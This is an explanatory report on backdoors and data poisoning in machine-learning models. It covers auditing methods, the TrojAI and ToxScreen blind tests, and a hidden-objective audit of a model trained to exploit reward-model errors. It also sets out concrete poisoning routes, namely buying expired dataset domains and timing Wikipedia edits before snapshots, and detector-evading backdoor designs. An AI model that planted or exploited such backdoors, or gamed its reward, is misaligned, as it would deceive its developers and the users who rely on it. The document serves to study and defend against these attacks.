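It may still be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works for some problems.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so that the answer for x equals the answer for x − u plus the answer for u. Instead of submitting the suspicious input x, the defender chooses u at random, submits x − u and u, and adds the two answers. If both inputs look like ordinary random ones, neither is likely to contain the trigger. The defender repeats this with different values of u and combines the results in a way that isn't sensitive to a few outliers.

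The method needs no access to the model's weights and assumes nothing about the model that the buyer can't check. It does assume that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as a shallow decision tree. Image recognition and conversation seem unlikely to fit this assumption, and the paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

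A more familiar defence is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. This can fail because a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen one. The 2022 paper proves that noise neutralises backdoors that change the input less than the noise does, but a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

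### Which guarantees are affordable for large models

Certificates take the least compute for small classifiers built on features from an existing network. Rosenfeld and colleagues could certify most predictions, each in about the time an ordinary prediction takes. Such a certificate covers the labels used to train the small classifier, but not poison in the network that supplies the features.

Certificates for a language model's post-training data are possible, but with 100 models voting, each token takes roughly 100 times as much computation. This might be acceptable for a decision such as whether an agent should transfer money, but probably not for every reply in a chat service.

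The voting method is impractical for pretraining. A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so withstanding the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. If that experiment's largest corpus, 260 billion tokens, were split among 500 models, each would get about 520 million tokens, far too few to train a capable model. A frontier developer can measure how much damage particular attacks do to pretraining, but has no practical way to prove that another attack couldn't do more.

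## Blind tests of whether auditors can find poison

Certificates are mostly infeasible for large models, so anyone who doubts a finished model has to examine it for poison. A blind test measures how well such an examination works. One team trains a set of models and plants backdoors in some of them. The auditors, who don't know the triggers, then say which models they think have backdoors, and the first team scores their answers.

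A blind test is closer to the developer's position before release than a resilience test, in which the tester already knows the trigger. A blind test can also include clean models to measure how often the auditors raise false alarms.

### What the auditors can examine

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate audits of the training data from audits of the model, which can be white-box or black-box.

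- With the training data, auditors can look for the poisoned examples themselves, as in the label audits on CIFAR-10, and trace where suspicious examples came from.
- With the weights, auditors can study the model's parameters and internal features, and use gradients to search for inputs that change its answers.
- With queries only, auditors have to guess which inputs might reveal a backdoor and read the answers.

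Auditors may also have a clean copy of the same model to compare with, or a collection of other poisoned models to learn from. Either makes the task easier, but an auditor of a new model may have neither.

### TrojAI

The largest series of blind tests is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and never see the training data.

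NIST and other test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest were simple networks for detecting malware, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models came in rounds, each devoted to a task such as classifying images, answering questions or playing a simple game. Most rounds had three sets of models:

- a public training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors
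- a withheld test set, on which research teams could try a new detector about twice a day
- a withheld holdout set, which showed whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the test set through repeated attempts

The teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no internet connection. The teams could not inspect the withheld models, so the detectors had to work without human help.

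The public training set gave the teams an advantage that a real auditor might not have, because its backdoors came from the same process as the withheld ones. IARPA reduced this advantage over time. The first image round had 1,000 public models, while some later rounds had only one clean and one poisoned model.

#### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a backdoor is to search for an input pattern that acts like a trigger. For an image classifier, the auditor takes some clean images, picks a possible target class t, and uses gradients to design a patch that minimises

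error in getting the answer t on the patched images + λ × size of the patch

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The auditor repeats this for every class. Turning pictures of dogs, cars and ships into "frog" normally takes a large patch, so if a tiny one works, the model may have a backdoor with "frog" as its target.

The search is slow when there are many possible targets. In one object-detection round, the detectors had ten minutes per model, but existing methods averaged 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

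Text is harder to audit than images because an auditor can't change a word slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel. The Purdue team's PICCOLO method replaces the unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradients can adjust. It uses these to find likely trigger words, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger.

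For large language models, the same team searched for the planted output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor trains a model to produce one fixed sentence, the model also learns which word follows which, so it may complete the sentence without the trigger when an auditor supplies the first word. Their method, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for continuations that the model produces with unusual certainty. BAIT is much less suited to a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because that behaviour has no fixed wording.

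#### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running the model on any input. An image classifier with a backdoor must assign almost any image that carries the trigger to the target class, along with that class's ordinary images. The final layer may therefore have unusually large positive weights for that class. One team added up the weights for each class and used a standard statistical test to check the totals for outliers.

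Other teams took models known to be clean or poisoned, calculated many statistics for each layer, such as the average, spread and largest values, and trained a classifier on those statistics. One such detector took less than an hour in six of the seven rounds that Reese and colleagues report.

Weight analysis works better when the auditor knows which public model an attacker started from, because subtracting the original weights leaves only the changes made in later training. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so the same weight may appear in different places. Sorting the weights first raised one detector's score on small MNIST networks from little better than guessing to 0.87, on the measure explained below.

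#### How the scores varied

The main measure in later rounds was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows some of the trigger reconstruction results listed by Reese and colleagues, with one score per team. A few of these methods look for related signs, such as text that the model has memorised unusually well.

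| Round | Models in the test set | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.71, 0.88, 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.61, 0.90, 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
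| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Weight analysis varied at least as much. One detector had an AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds, but only 0.72 in another and 0.75 in the 2023 object-detection round. A simpler method, which fitted a straight boundary between clean and poisoned weights, scored 0.96 or more in several rounds, including the 2022 object-detection round, but was close to guessing in the 2023 one. Detection also became less accurate as models grew, when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same.

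Detectors often failed on models from another round. In one comparison of three image-classification rounds, a detector that did well on the second round did poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors became more general with each round, but none of those it submitted to the second round worked well on the third. Detectors generally did better on public models than on withheld ones. They did about equally well on the test and holdout sets, so the teams don't seem to have gained much from repeated attempts.

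The perfect scores on language models are weak evidence because the test set had only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would have a 12% chance of flagging none of them. The backdoors were also simple, with random sentences as both the triggers and the planted outputs, and every model was a fine-tuned version of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On a broader set of 125 language models, most of which the Purdue team had fine-tuned themselves, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98.

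#### False alarms and final lessons

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model can misclassify one class so often that it looks poisoned, and a search for triggers can find patches that fool a clean model. The executive summary calls such weaknesses "natural Trojans", and they resemble the tennis ball that makes an unpoisoned classifier output the label "tennis ball".

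The Purdue team tried to filter out natural triggers by comparing each reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, a patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose is probably natural. The filter raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

The test teams also made the task clearer by training models to be accurate and to resist misleading patches, and they left out models that weren't accurate enough. A developer's own model may not have been screened this way, so detectors could raise more false alarms in practice.

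Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, and that weight analysis is faster but works best on small models. Moving a method to a new domain took substantial work. Despite the perfect scores, they are pessimistic about detection in large language models. They say that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because a trigger could be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

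They also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without harming the model. IARPA scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of the model's ordinary performance it kept. The best score in the language-model round was 0.52, and even that overstates how well the repairs worked, because clean models automatically got full marks for removing the attack.

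### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for language models. The auditor has the weights and knows which kind of behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model and can't be sure the model is poisoned.

The collection contains about 800 backdoored models, made by fine-tuning six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four aims: to make a model obey harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or speak negatively about one famous person. The triggers include:

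- the word "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027", where clean examples have 2026
- phrases that refer to Joe Biden
- prompts written in Gen Z slang
- any discussion of the targeted person, with no added words

The paper claims to evaluate four methods for finding the trigger, three of them gradient-based. It describes only two gradient-based methods and gives no table of their scores.

The simplest method, a look-up, adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

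However, the look-up was not fully blind. Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates and put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor would have to find both the trigger and its position. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts already takes 3.6 million answers, and those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so the method can't simply be extended to longer phrases.

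The first gradient-based method, GCG, searches for five tokens that make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The second also pushes the model's internal features away from those associated with refusing. According to the paper, the two methods never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

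The look-up had a similar problem. On one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger ranked first and made the model obey harmful requests 97% of the time. But on Llama-3.1-8B models poisoned for this purpose, the typical random token also worked about half the time. The trigger also ranked first on a Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to label harmful messages, but this rank was uninformative because 97% of random tokens made the model answer "safe". On another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

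Some of the backdoors were also too weak to test a search method properly, since even a good method might miss them. The strongest backdoor for a negative tone worked only 5% of the time on OLMo-3-7B and 8% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Hughes and colleagues suggest another measurement for telling planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. They calculate how strongly the input affects the link between the model's parameters and a behaviour such as refusing. Triggers tend to weaken this link more than jailbreaks do. When the researchers kept only the candidates that reduced the link to 80% or less of its normal strength, they removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. However, their description of the method gives a stricter cutoff of 70%. If they chose 80% after seeing the results, it may not work as well on new models.

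An auditor may not need the exact trigger phrase to find a backdoor, because a similar phrase can also set it off. A backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. The backdoor that targets a famous person is harder to find, because it has no trigger phrase and the auditor would have to suspect the right person.

The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark for truthfulness, differed by up to 10% from those of matched clean models, while average benchmark scores hardly changed. Hughes and colleagues propose this as a sign of tampering. But the comparison requires a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which they assume the auditor doesn't have.

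### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a related blind test with teams of people instead of automatic detectors. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models used to score answers during post-training. This affected the language model's behaviour in many situations and didn't depend on a trigger.

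Four teams examined the model without knowing what its hidden objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team was limited to queries, so the difference could also be due to skill or luck. All four teams examined the same altered model, so the exercise couldn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

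Queries alone can sometimes reveal that a model has been altered. Hughes and colleagues cite *AuditBench* (2026) for the finding that when some altered models are asked the right questions, their answers disclose the modification.

### Why most alarms may be false

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but the share among models awaiting release is presumably much lower. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

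| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, about 1.8%. If half the models were poisoned, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

For half of a detector's alarms to be right when 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, it can wrongly flag only 0.09% of clean models. Confirming a rate that low would take thousands of clean models. The largest test set in the TrojAI table had 504 models, about half of them clean. Even if a detector flagged none of the clean ones, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, and only about 7% of its alarms would then be right. AUC doesn't show the false-alarm rate at a particular cutoff, because it measures how well a detector ranks models overall.

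An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. Alarms from trigger reconstruction are easier to investigate because the method gives the auditor an input to try, while weight analysis gives a suspicion score without showing what the backdoor does. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models with little computation, then trigger reconstruction to check the suspicious ones. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, about 24% of the models that failed both would be poisoned. The errors probably aren't independent, since a badly trained model could fail both checks.

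### What a clean result supports

In the same example, 10 of the 94,915 models that passed are poisoned. Passing lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, which is useful evidence if the detector really catches 90% of backdoors.

That 90% applies only to backdoors like those in the test. If the detector caught 90% of small image patches but only 10% of triggers based on a concept, passing would lower the chance of a concept-triggered backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,056. An auditor who reports a clean result should therefore say which kinds of backdoor the method has found in blind tests, how often it found them, and what access it needed. A clean result cannot rule out the provably undetectable backdoors that a malicious trainer could plant.

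The backdoors planted for these tests may be easier to find than real ones. Many in TrojAI and ToxScreen have a short trigger or a fixed output, and most ToxScreen models had poison in 10% of their fine-tuning data. A real attacker could also test a backdoor against published detectors. As part of TrojAI, a team at Indiana University designed GRASP, an attack that evades gradient-based trigger reconstruction. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, one of them a company or government name that developers are unlikely to use in their own tests.

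There are also reasons to think real backdoors could be easier to find. TrojAI's detectors had to work automatically and often quickly, while the developer of an important model could pay specialists to examine it for weeks with access to the training data. A real attacker may not control the training process, and the backdoor might respond to many phrases that the attacker never intended. Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to behave like the originals on clean inputs, backdoors that made them obey harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint. The technique did work on some of the smaller models for backdoors that produced a negative tone.

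Nobody can say which of these differences matters more without a collection of known real backdoors. Testers can at least let others design some of the test cases. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises, organised by the US government, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. If auditors then examined those models without being told what the companies had done, the results would depend less on the testers' idea of what a backdoor looks like.

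## What is known about real attackers

In all the experiments so far, the attackers were researchers. Public evidence about real attackers is thin, and people often mix up three kinds of record:

- confirmed manipulation, where an attacker demonstrably interfered with a learning system
- attempts, where someone published material that could poison a model, but nobody has shown that it affected training
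- demonstrations, where researchers showed that an attacker could get material into a dataset

People also confuse training data with retrieved pages, which a chatbot looks up on the web while it answers, and with live input, which is whatever a user types. Only corrupting training data counts as data poisoning. The remedies differ because a developer can immediately block a website from a chatbot's searches, but what a model has learned stays until further training changes it.

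### Spam filters and Tay

The 2008 attack on a spam filter was a research experiment, but spammers have also tried to poison filters in use. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These false reports are a form of label flipping, meant to put wrong labels into the filter's training data. There is good documentation of the reports, but not of how they affected the filter.

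Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. This may not have been data poisoning. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations, but Tay would also repeat a message when a user asked it to, which requires no learning. It isn't clear how many of the abusive posts were repeated on request and how many came from what Tay had learned.

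### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that republish Russian propaganda. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, about 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network's main targets were probably AI models. Its researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

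NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers (Meduza, 2025). Since NewsGuard asked about stories the network was promoting, the rate for ordinary questions about Russia or Ukraine could be much lower.

Meduza, in a headline, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy both stated as fact that the network had flooded training data, but NewsGuard wrote about "retrieved data". At least two of the chatbots, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, routinely search the web, so they could have repeated a claim from a page they had just looked up. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to show whether the claims came from training data or from search results.

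More evidence points to retrieval. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst to trace links to the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports such links in Wikipedia articles, X's Community Notes and chatbot answers. A chatbot that links to a page has most likely just retrieved it.

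DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks at training data more directly, by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. That is about 0.002% of the roughly two billion items in one monthly release, but far more than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in the language-model experiments. The comparison is loose, because those 250 documents all trained the same response to one phrase, whereas training data contains many other accounts of the events in a propaganda article.

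DFRLab then tested whether archived propaganda had entered a model's training data. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue the text.

- The model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about US-Ukrainian "biolabs" almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It did not reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
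- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites. These pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archived copies that DFRLab checked were empty.

The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so this test provides no evidence about Pravda itself. It shows that at least one propaganda article, or a copy of it, was almost certainly in one model's training data. This is a narrower claim than DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". Reciting an article from its opening doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions, and an article the model fails to recite may still have been in its training data.

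### Artists and activists

Some artists and activists poison data to protest against companies that train models on their work. Tools such as Nightshade alter an image before the artist posts it, so that it looks almost the same to a person but is harder for a model to learn from. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading text for the same reason.

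These campaigns target training data, but there's no good public evidence that they have made a commercial model worse. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and clean their data before training. Outsiders usually can't tell how much altered material gets through.

Some apparent poisoning successes may not involve training. Wilkowski (2026) recounts in *AI poisoning* that Google's AI Overviews still described Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a cat who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese, in February 2026. AI Overviews summarises search results, so Google most likely retrieved a page containing the story. Wilkowski doubts that such tricks count as resistance to the use of creative work in AI.

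### Placing poison in a web-scale dataset

The Pravda network's operators can publish as much as they like but can't choose which pages a developer uses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates two ways to place content in datasets that developers already download.

**Expired domains.** Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, partly because of storage costs and copyright, so each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have a useful word in their captions.

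The table shows the share of each of five datasets that was on expired domains, and the minimum share an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
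| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher shares for its ten original datasets, from 0.02% to 0.79%. The shares tend to be smaller for newer datasets, but they can amount to many more images. For $1,000, an attacker could control about 190 images in PubFig and about 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. For $60 a year, they could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

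The attack affects only developers who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they took 1,000 images whose captions contained the word and replaced them all with one unrelated image. After training, the model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the ten chosen images. In a similar test, they paired harmless images with captions marked as unsafe, and an image generator's safety filter then flagged 90% of those images. Each target required poisoning only 0.00025% of the dataset. All these results came from a single training run.

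**Timed Wikipedia edits.** Developers who train on Wikipedia usually use its official snapshots, which copy English Wikipedia twice a month. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get false text into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Each snapshot copies articles in a fixed order and at a similar speed, so the attacker can estimate when an article's turn will come:

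expected time = start of this snapshot + (time copied in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after starting, the next one will probably take about five hours to reach it. These predictions were usually accurate to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They based this on the predictions and on how long volunteers had taken to reverse earlier edits. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. An attacker would be unlikely to reach these figures, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive users. But a much smaller share could be enough for a targeted attack.

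### Fixes and their costs

Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets include a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes, so a developer can discard any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three newer datasets came out without hashes after the researchers first published their findings.

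Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose two-thirds of the dataset, which helps to explain why some developers choose not to enforce it.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over a longer period, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted moderators could correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

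Reviewers of the paper by Carlini and colleagues objected that buying expired domains works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. But hashes and delayed snapshots would not stop someone from publishing new pages for Common Crawl to collect, as the Pravda network does, because Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a new page with and no moderators to review it.

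The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain whose new owner served different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with at least one changed image and could have missed a small attack.

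### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, more than chose any other attack, and four chose backdoors. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of the chatbot Tay may have contributed to the concern about poisoning. Only three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems.

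The interviews measured how concerned organisations were about attacks, not how often attacks happen. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, and none was a start-up. The answers about the most damaging attack add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware than about attacks on machine learning, which the analyst said looked "futuristic".

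In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced. Some reported poisoning, so it does happen outside laboratories, but ordinary security problems appeared to be a bigger concern. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, and some of those they approached declined because they knew too little about the subject. Participants could report only attacks they had noticed. They also tended to confuse deliberate attacks with accidental failures, so some of the poisoning they reported may never have happened.

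### Whether published attacks assume too much access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners to compare the access attackers have in published research with the access outsiders have in practice. Only 6.6% said third parties could access their training data, and 71.6% said it was inaccessible. A backdoor attack also requires submitting inputs to the finished model, and 4.7% allowed outsiders both kinds of access.

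Outsiders might still reach the data indirectly, by changing public sources before the developer collects from them. The next table compares the share of training data altered by attacks in published papers with the share that practitioners took from public sources.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Practitioners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
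| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

Most papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, which was the least common range in practice. The real gap is probably larger, because one attacker could rarely alter all the public data that a company uses. A hospital that trains on its own records has little reason to prepare for an outsider who can alter 20% of them.

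Research on federated learning supports the same conclusion. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, realistic limits on compromised phones removed most of the damage. Grosse and colleagues also cite the observation that real "attackers don't compute gradients". The false reports sent to Gmail are an example, because they required many accounts but no knowledge of the model.

However, the survey doesn't show that companies are safe. Almost half the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker could poison the original model without touching the company's data. Grosse and colleagues also stress that some attacks need very little poisoned data, and that participants could describe only the access they knew about. The survey's margin of error is about six percentage points.

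The survey also provides little evidence about frontier language models. More than half the participants used data with 10 to 1,000 features per example, and the researchers excluded people who only used systems such as ChatGPT. A company that trains on a small private dataset faces different attackers from a developer that trains on much of the public web. The criticism that published attacks require unrealistic access is convincing for the private dataset, especially when the test uses a poisoning rate of 10% or more. It is weaker for web-scale training, where Carlini and colleagues needed little money and no inside knowledge to gain control of thousands of images.

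### How simulated and real attackers differ

Testers usually choose a goal for the simulated attack that is easy to score, such as gibberish or a wrong label. A propaganda network might be satisfied with slightly changing many answers, which an attack success rate for one trigger would not measure. Artists might achieve their goal if companies stopped using their work, even if no model got worse.

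Outsiders rarely have white-box access to a commercial system, but some of the information they need is public. Attackers can use a dataset's list of web addresses to find domains to buy, and they can practise on open models.

Testers often set the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, while real attackers pay for accounts, domains or articles. Even millions of articles may leave little poisoned data in the final dataset if the developer removes duplicates and low-quality pages. But $60 worth of domains can be enough to poison a dataset if the attacker chooses them well.

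An experiment ends after a planned number of training runs, but someone who buys an expired domain can wait years for a developer to download a dataset that links to it. Some of the Pravda stories in NewsGuard's test dated from 2022. Spammers usually have less time, because their messages have to get through while the campaign is running.

Most tests poison only one dataset, but the same propaganda could reach a chatbot through Common Crawl, Wikipedia and a live web search. Testing each route separately could miss their combined effect, as happened with the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted across two stages of post-training.

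Attackers can adapt after a model is released. A spammer can send a message, check whether it arrives and try something else. People who poison web pages get slower feedback, but they can query each new model and publish more of whatever seems to work. The results of a pre-release test can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

Some of these differences make simulated attackers stronger than real ones, and others make them weaker. A test that lets the attacker control 20% of the data may overstate the danger from strangers and still miss an attack that takes two years and uses several routes.

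### Why few known incidents don't establish safety

People can report only the attacks they notice. Posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay were public and offensive, so thousands of people saw them. A backdoor with a rare trigger might never be noticed, because its victim could mistake the result for an ordinary error.

Suppose there are 1,000 developers, attackers have planted backdoors in 50 of their models, and each backdoor has a 2% chance of becoming public. On average, one case would become known, and the chance that none would is

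(1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 36%

The number of known cases can't show how common backdoors are without an estimate of how often people discover them. There would be one known case if only one model had a backdoor and people always noticed backdoors, but also if many models had backdoors and people had found only one.

The way people collect incidents adds to the problem. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Six used media reports, which favour visible failures at well-known companies. The only one built from anonymous reports had 32 entries, although companies may be more willing to report embarrassing attacks anonymously.

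Collections can also make poisoning look more common than it is. Bieringer and colleagues list the poisoning of language models among notable attacks that can affect real systems. They cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues, presumably the published version of the web-scale study, which found no evidence of a real attack.

Successful poisoning may really be rare. Grosse and colleagues suggest that one reason for the small number of known incidents may be that few of the systems they surveyed were open to these attacks. To find out how rare poisoning is, investigators would have to examine a representative sample of deployed models and their training data, including those that nobody suspects have been poisoned.

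## What laws, standards and developers require before release

A law or standard can require developers to address poisoning before release, even though nobody knows how common it is. It might require them to take precautions, test whether the precautions work, or withhold a system that fails the test. A developer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a lender that filters its training data and records where the data came from has taken precautions, even if it has never poisoned a copy of the data to test them. A developer can also test a model's resilience and release it despite a bad result.

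### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) explicitly mentions data poisoning. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applicants, and many that act as safety components in regulated products. It doesn't apply to ordinary spam filters.

Under Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The inclusion of pre-trained components matters to the many developers who fine-tune models from third parties. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a stranger who edits web pages better than a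 contractor who already has access to the data.

Article 15(5) doesn't specify how many poisoned samples a system must withstand, set a maximum attack success rate (ASR), or require a simulated attack.

Article 9 imposes a general duty on providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. A lender could meet part of this duty with a resilience test, for example by deciding beforehand that fifty poisoned loan records must not give a backdoor an ASR above 5%. But the lender would choose the number of records, the threshold and the attack. Another lender might flip some labels at random, or argue that strict access controls make a poisoning test unnecessary.

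A provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system that fails to meet the Act's requirements, and must correct, withdraw or recall one that turns out not to meet them. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses the system itself and doesn't need an outside body's approval first. Outside assessment is more common for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices.

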